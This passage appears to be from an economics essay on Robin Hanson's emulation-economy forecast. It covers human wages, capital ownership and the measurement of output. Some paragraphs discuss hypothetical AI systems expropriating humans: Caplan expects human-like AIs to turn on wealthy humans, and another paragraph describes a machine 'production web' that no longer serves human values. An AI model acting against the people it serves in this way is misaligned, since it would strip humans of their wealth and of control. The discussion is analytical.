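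Caplan's short assessment of the book on Econlib depends on whose welfare is counted. He thinks Hanson tacitly assumes that emulations are as human as we are, since only about 2% of the book concerns biological humans. Caplan finds the scenario very bright for biological humans, who would enjoy immense prosperity. If emulations are conscious, he expects their lives to be hard or even hellish, but he doubts that simulations would be conscious at all.

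### What happens to human wages

Machines lower the wages of people whose work they take over and raise the wages of people whose work complements theirs. Hanson's example is the mass-produced car of the 1920s, which raised the pay of machinists and designers but lowered that of saddle makers and stable hands. So far the gains have mostly outweighed the losses. He thinks that if machines could do nearly every job, wages might rise or fall, depending on what work was left.

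Some customers might pay extra for a human waiter or entertainer. In Hanson's machine-intelligence model, human wages rise with world product if such work keeps a constant share of the economy. If labour's share dropped at once from 25% to 5% and stayed there, human wages would fall by four-fifths, but at the model's new growth rate they would recover in about five and a half years and keep rising (author's calculation). Without this demand for human workers, human wages eventually fall with computer prices, unless there are always some jobs in which people's advantage keeps growing.

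Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, considers machines that could replace people in every task, including physical work. In his model, the wage is what one more worker adds to output:

wage = a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b

Here A is technology, L is all labour including machines, and K is other capital. The exponents a and b add up to less than 1 if land or another fixed resource is essential. Suppose a is 0.6, b is 0.3 and land accounts for the remaining 0.1. If labour increases a thousandfold and nothing else changes, wages fall by 94%. If capital also increases a thousandfold, wages fall by half, and doubling technology would cancel out that fall. In that case, rent per acre rises 500-fold even without better technology (author's calculations).

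Barnett expects technology to keep wages up for many years after such machines spread, but not indefinitely, because technology must eventually approach physical limits. Productivity growth of only 1% a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 in 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once technology neared its limits, land and energy would become the main constraints, as land was before industry. In a human-only economy, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because people die and labour becomes scarcer. But if machines needed less energy than people to do the same work, wages could settle at a level too low for any human to live on.

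A common reply is that people would always have a comparative advantage in something, meaning that they would give up less than machines by doing it. Barnett answers that this guarantees gains from trade but not a wage that buys enough food. He guesses that human wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. Those dates can't come from his argument about physical limits, since he says the limits are far away. But an economy that doubled every month would run short of land and energy much sooner (author's inference).

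In *Economic growth under transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek treat output growth, wage growth and labour's share of income as separate questions, and they focus on long-run effects rather than the transition. In Hanson's forecast, the next mode lasts only a year or two, so the transition could determine whether many people reach the long run with any income (author's inference).

### Who owns the machines

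Hanson is optimistic about humans because he expects the wealth of people who own land, or businesses that build, maintain or supply machines, to grow about as fast as the economy. Even a small part of that wealth should then be enough to live on comfortably. In *The Age of Em*, the human share of all wealth falls, but total human wealth rises fast.

In the thousandfold example, if humans own all the capital at the start, their capital income averages $5,000 each. Even if their share of capital fell to a tenth by the end, the average would be $500,000 (author's calculations). Someone who owned no capital would receive none of this income.

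How much a person would need to own depends on the growth rate. The table assumes that investments earn a return equal to the growth rate, that the owner spends the entire return, and that the prices of what people need stay the same (author's calculations).

| Growth of the economy | Investment needed for $20,000 a year |
|---|---|
| 830% a year, doubling monthly | $2,400 |
| 45%, Hanson's machine-intelligence model | $44,000 |
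| 30%, Davidson's threshold | $67,000 |
| 10% | $200,000 |

Very modest holdings are therefore enough to live on only if growth is close to Hanson's fastest forecasts. With growth of 10% or even 30% a year, wages could disappear long before small savings could replace them. Higher rents would also increase the holdings required, since people, unlike software, need land for food and housing.

Mechanize's *Life after work* makes a similar argument to Hanson's. Mechanize, a company with a commercial interest in automating work, expects most families to benefit enormously because they already own some assets, such as homes and retirement savings. It concedes that people with almost no capital might lead dreary lives or even starve if they relied on wages alone. Government payments could support them, and Mechanize calculates that higher tax revenue could fund an average of over $150,000 a year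 per American adult. These payments would depend on governments being able and willing to tax the owners of capital.

Owning capital would also give people more power than it does now. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* points out that machines are easy to buy with money, while talent is hard to buy. If talent were software, rich owners could buy it too and would depend much less on other people's cooperation (author's inference).

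Other critics doubt that humans could keep what they owned. *How much of their original capital did the French nobility retain* compares future shareholders to aristocrats before the French Revolution. It argues that people save for retirement assuming the law will stop anyone from stealing their shares, and that powerful AI threatens the economy in which that assumption makes sense. Hanson instead compares future humans to today's retirees, who no longer produce anything but whom workers rarely kill or rob. He also argues that machines closely integrated into human society would have little reason for war, since wars mostly happen between separate groups, and he recommends mixing human and emulation institutions.

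Caplan thinks humans would stay in charge of politics and business if AI systems were psychologically robot-like. If they were more like people, he thinks they would develop a separate identity within a few of their generations and probably turn on the humans, who would hold most of the wealth while contributing nothing.

Fast minds increase the risk of expropriation, because many emulation generations pass within one human lifetime. At 1,000 times human speed, 25 calendar years contain about 1,000 emulation generations. If each generation brought a 0.1% risk of expropriation, the total risk would be 63%. Over the one or two years that Hanson expects the mode to last, the total risk would be only 4 to 8% (author's calculations). The real risk per generation is unknown, and a law that survived one generation might be more likely to survive the next.

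Growiec and Prettner expect people to hand decisions over to AI even without a conflict, because firms that kept slower human managers would lose to firms that didn't. They cite the possibility of a "production web", a network of companies that trade with one another without human involvement and no longer serve human values. Output per human could then be enormous while humans received almost none of it.

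### Measuring output in a fast mode

Measured growth depends on the prices that statisticians use to add up different goods. The historian Jan Luiten van Zanden worried that Maddison's use of 1990 prices would distort comparisons as far back as 1820. He made a separate estimate of Javanese output, adjusted for prices at the time, which largely agreed with Maddison's. It put income per person in Java at about a third of the Dutch level. But direct evidence such as real wages, diet and height showed a smaller gap between Java and the Netherlands.

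In a fast mode, the problem could be far larger. Suppose an economy starts with $50 of computing and $50 of food and housing. The quantity of computing then grows 10,000-fold while its price falls by 99.9%, and the quantity of food and housing doubles at an unchanged price. Output has risen 5,000-fold at the old prices but only 12-fold at the new ones. The geometric mean of the two, a common compromise, is about 245-fold (author's calculations). The lowest figure reflects a point Aghion, Jones and Jones emphasise, that growth depends on what is essential but hard to improve. None of the figures is wrong, so a forecast that output will double every month means little unless the forecaster says which prices it uses.

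Whether emulations count as people or as equipment affects total output as well as output per person. World product leaves out goods that firms use up in production, so statisticians count a farmhand's dinner as consumption and a plough horse's hay as a cost. In the thousandfold example, emulations spend their wages on the hardware and energy that keep them running. If they count as people, this spending is consumption and world product at the start is $100 trillion. If they count as equipment, the spending is a cost of production and world product at the start is $40 trillion (author's calculation).

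A reader of Caplan's post suggested that output could triple every day if machines sold one another poems. Suppose two machines each sell the other $1 trillion of poems. If they are people who enjoy poetry, world product rises by $2 trillion. If they are company software and the poems are business inputs, the sales cancel out and world product doesn't change (author's calculation). Energy use and the amount of hardware would be harder to inflate this way, but they wouldn't reflect improvements in efficiency.

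Economic growth would also seem slower to fast minds. If the economy doubled every month, a human would see it grow several-thousand-fold in a year. An emulation running 1,000 times faster would experience about 83 years between doublings, or growth of about 0.8% per subjective year (author's calculations). That is slower than American income per person has grown since 1870.
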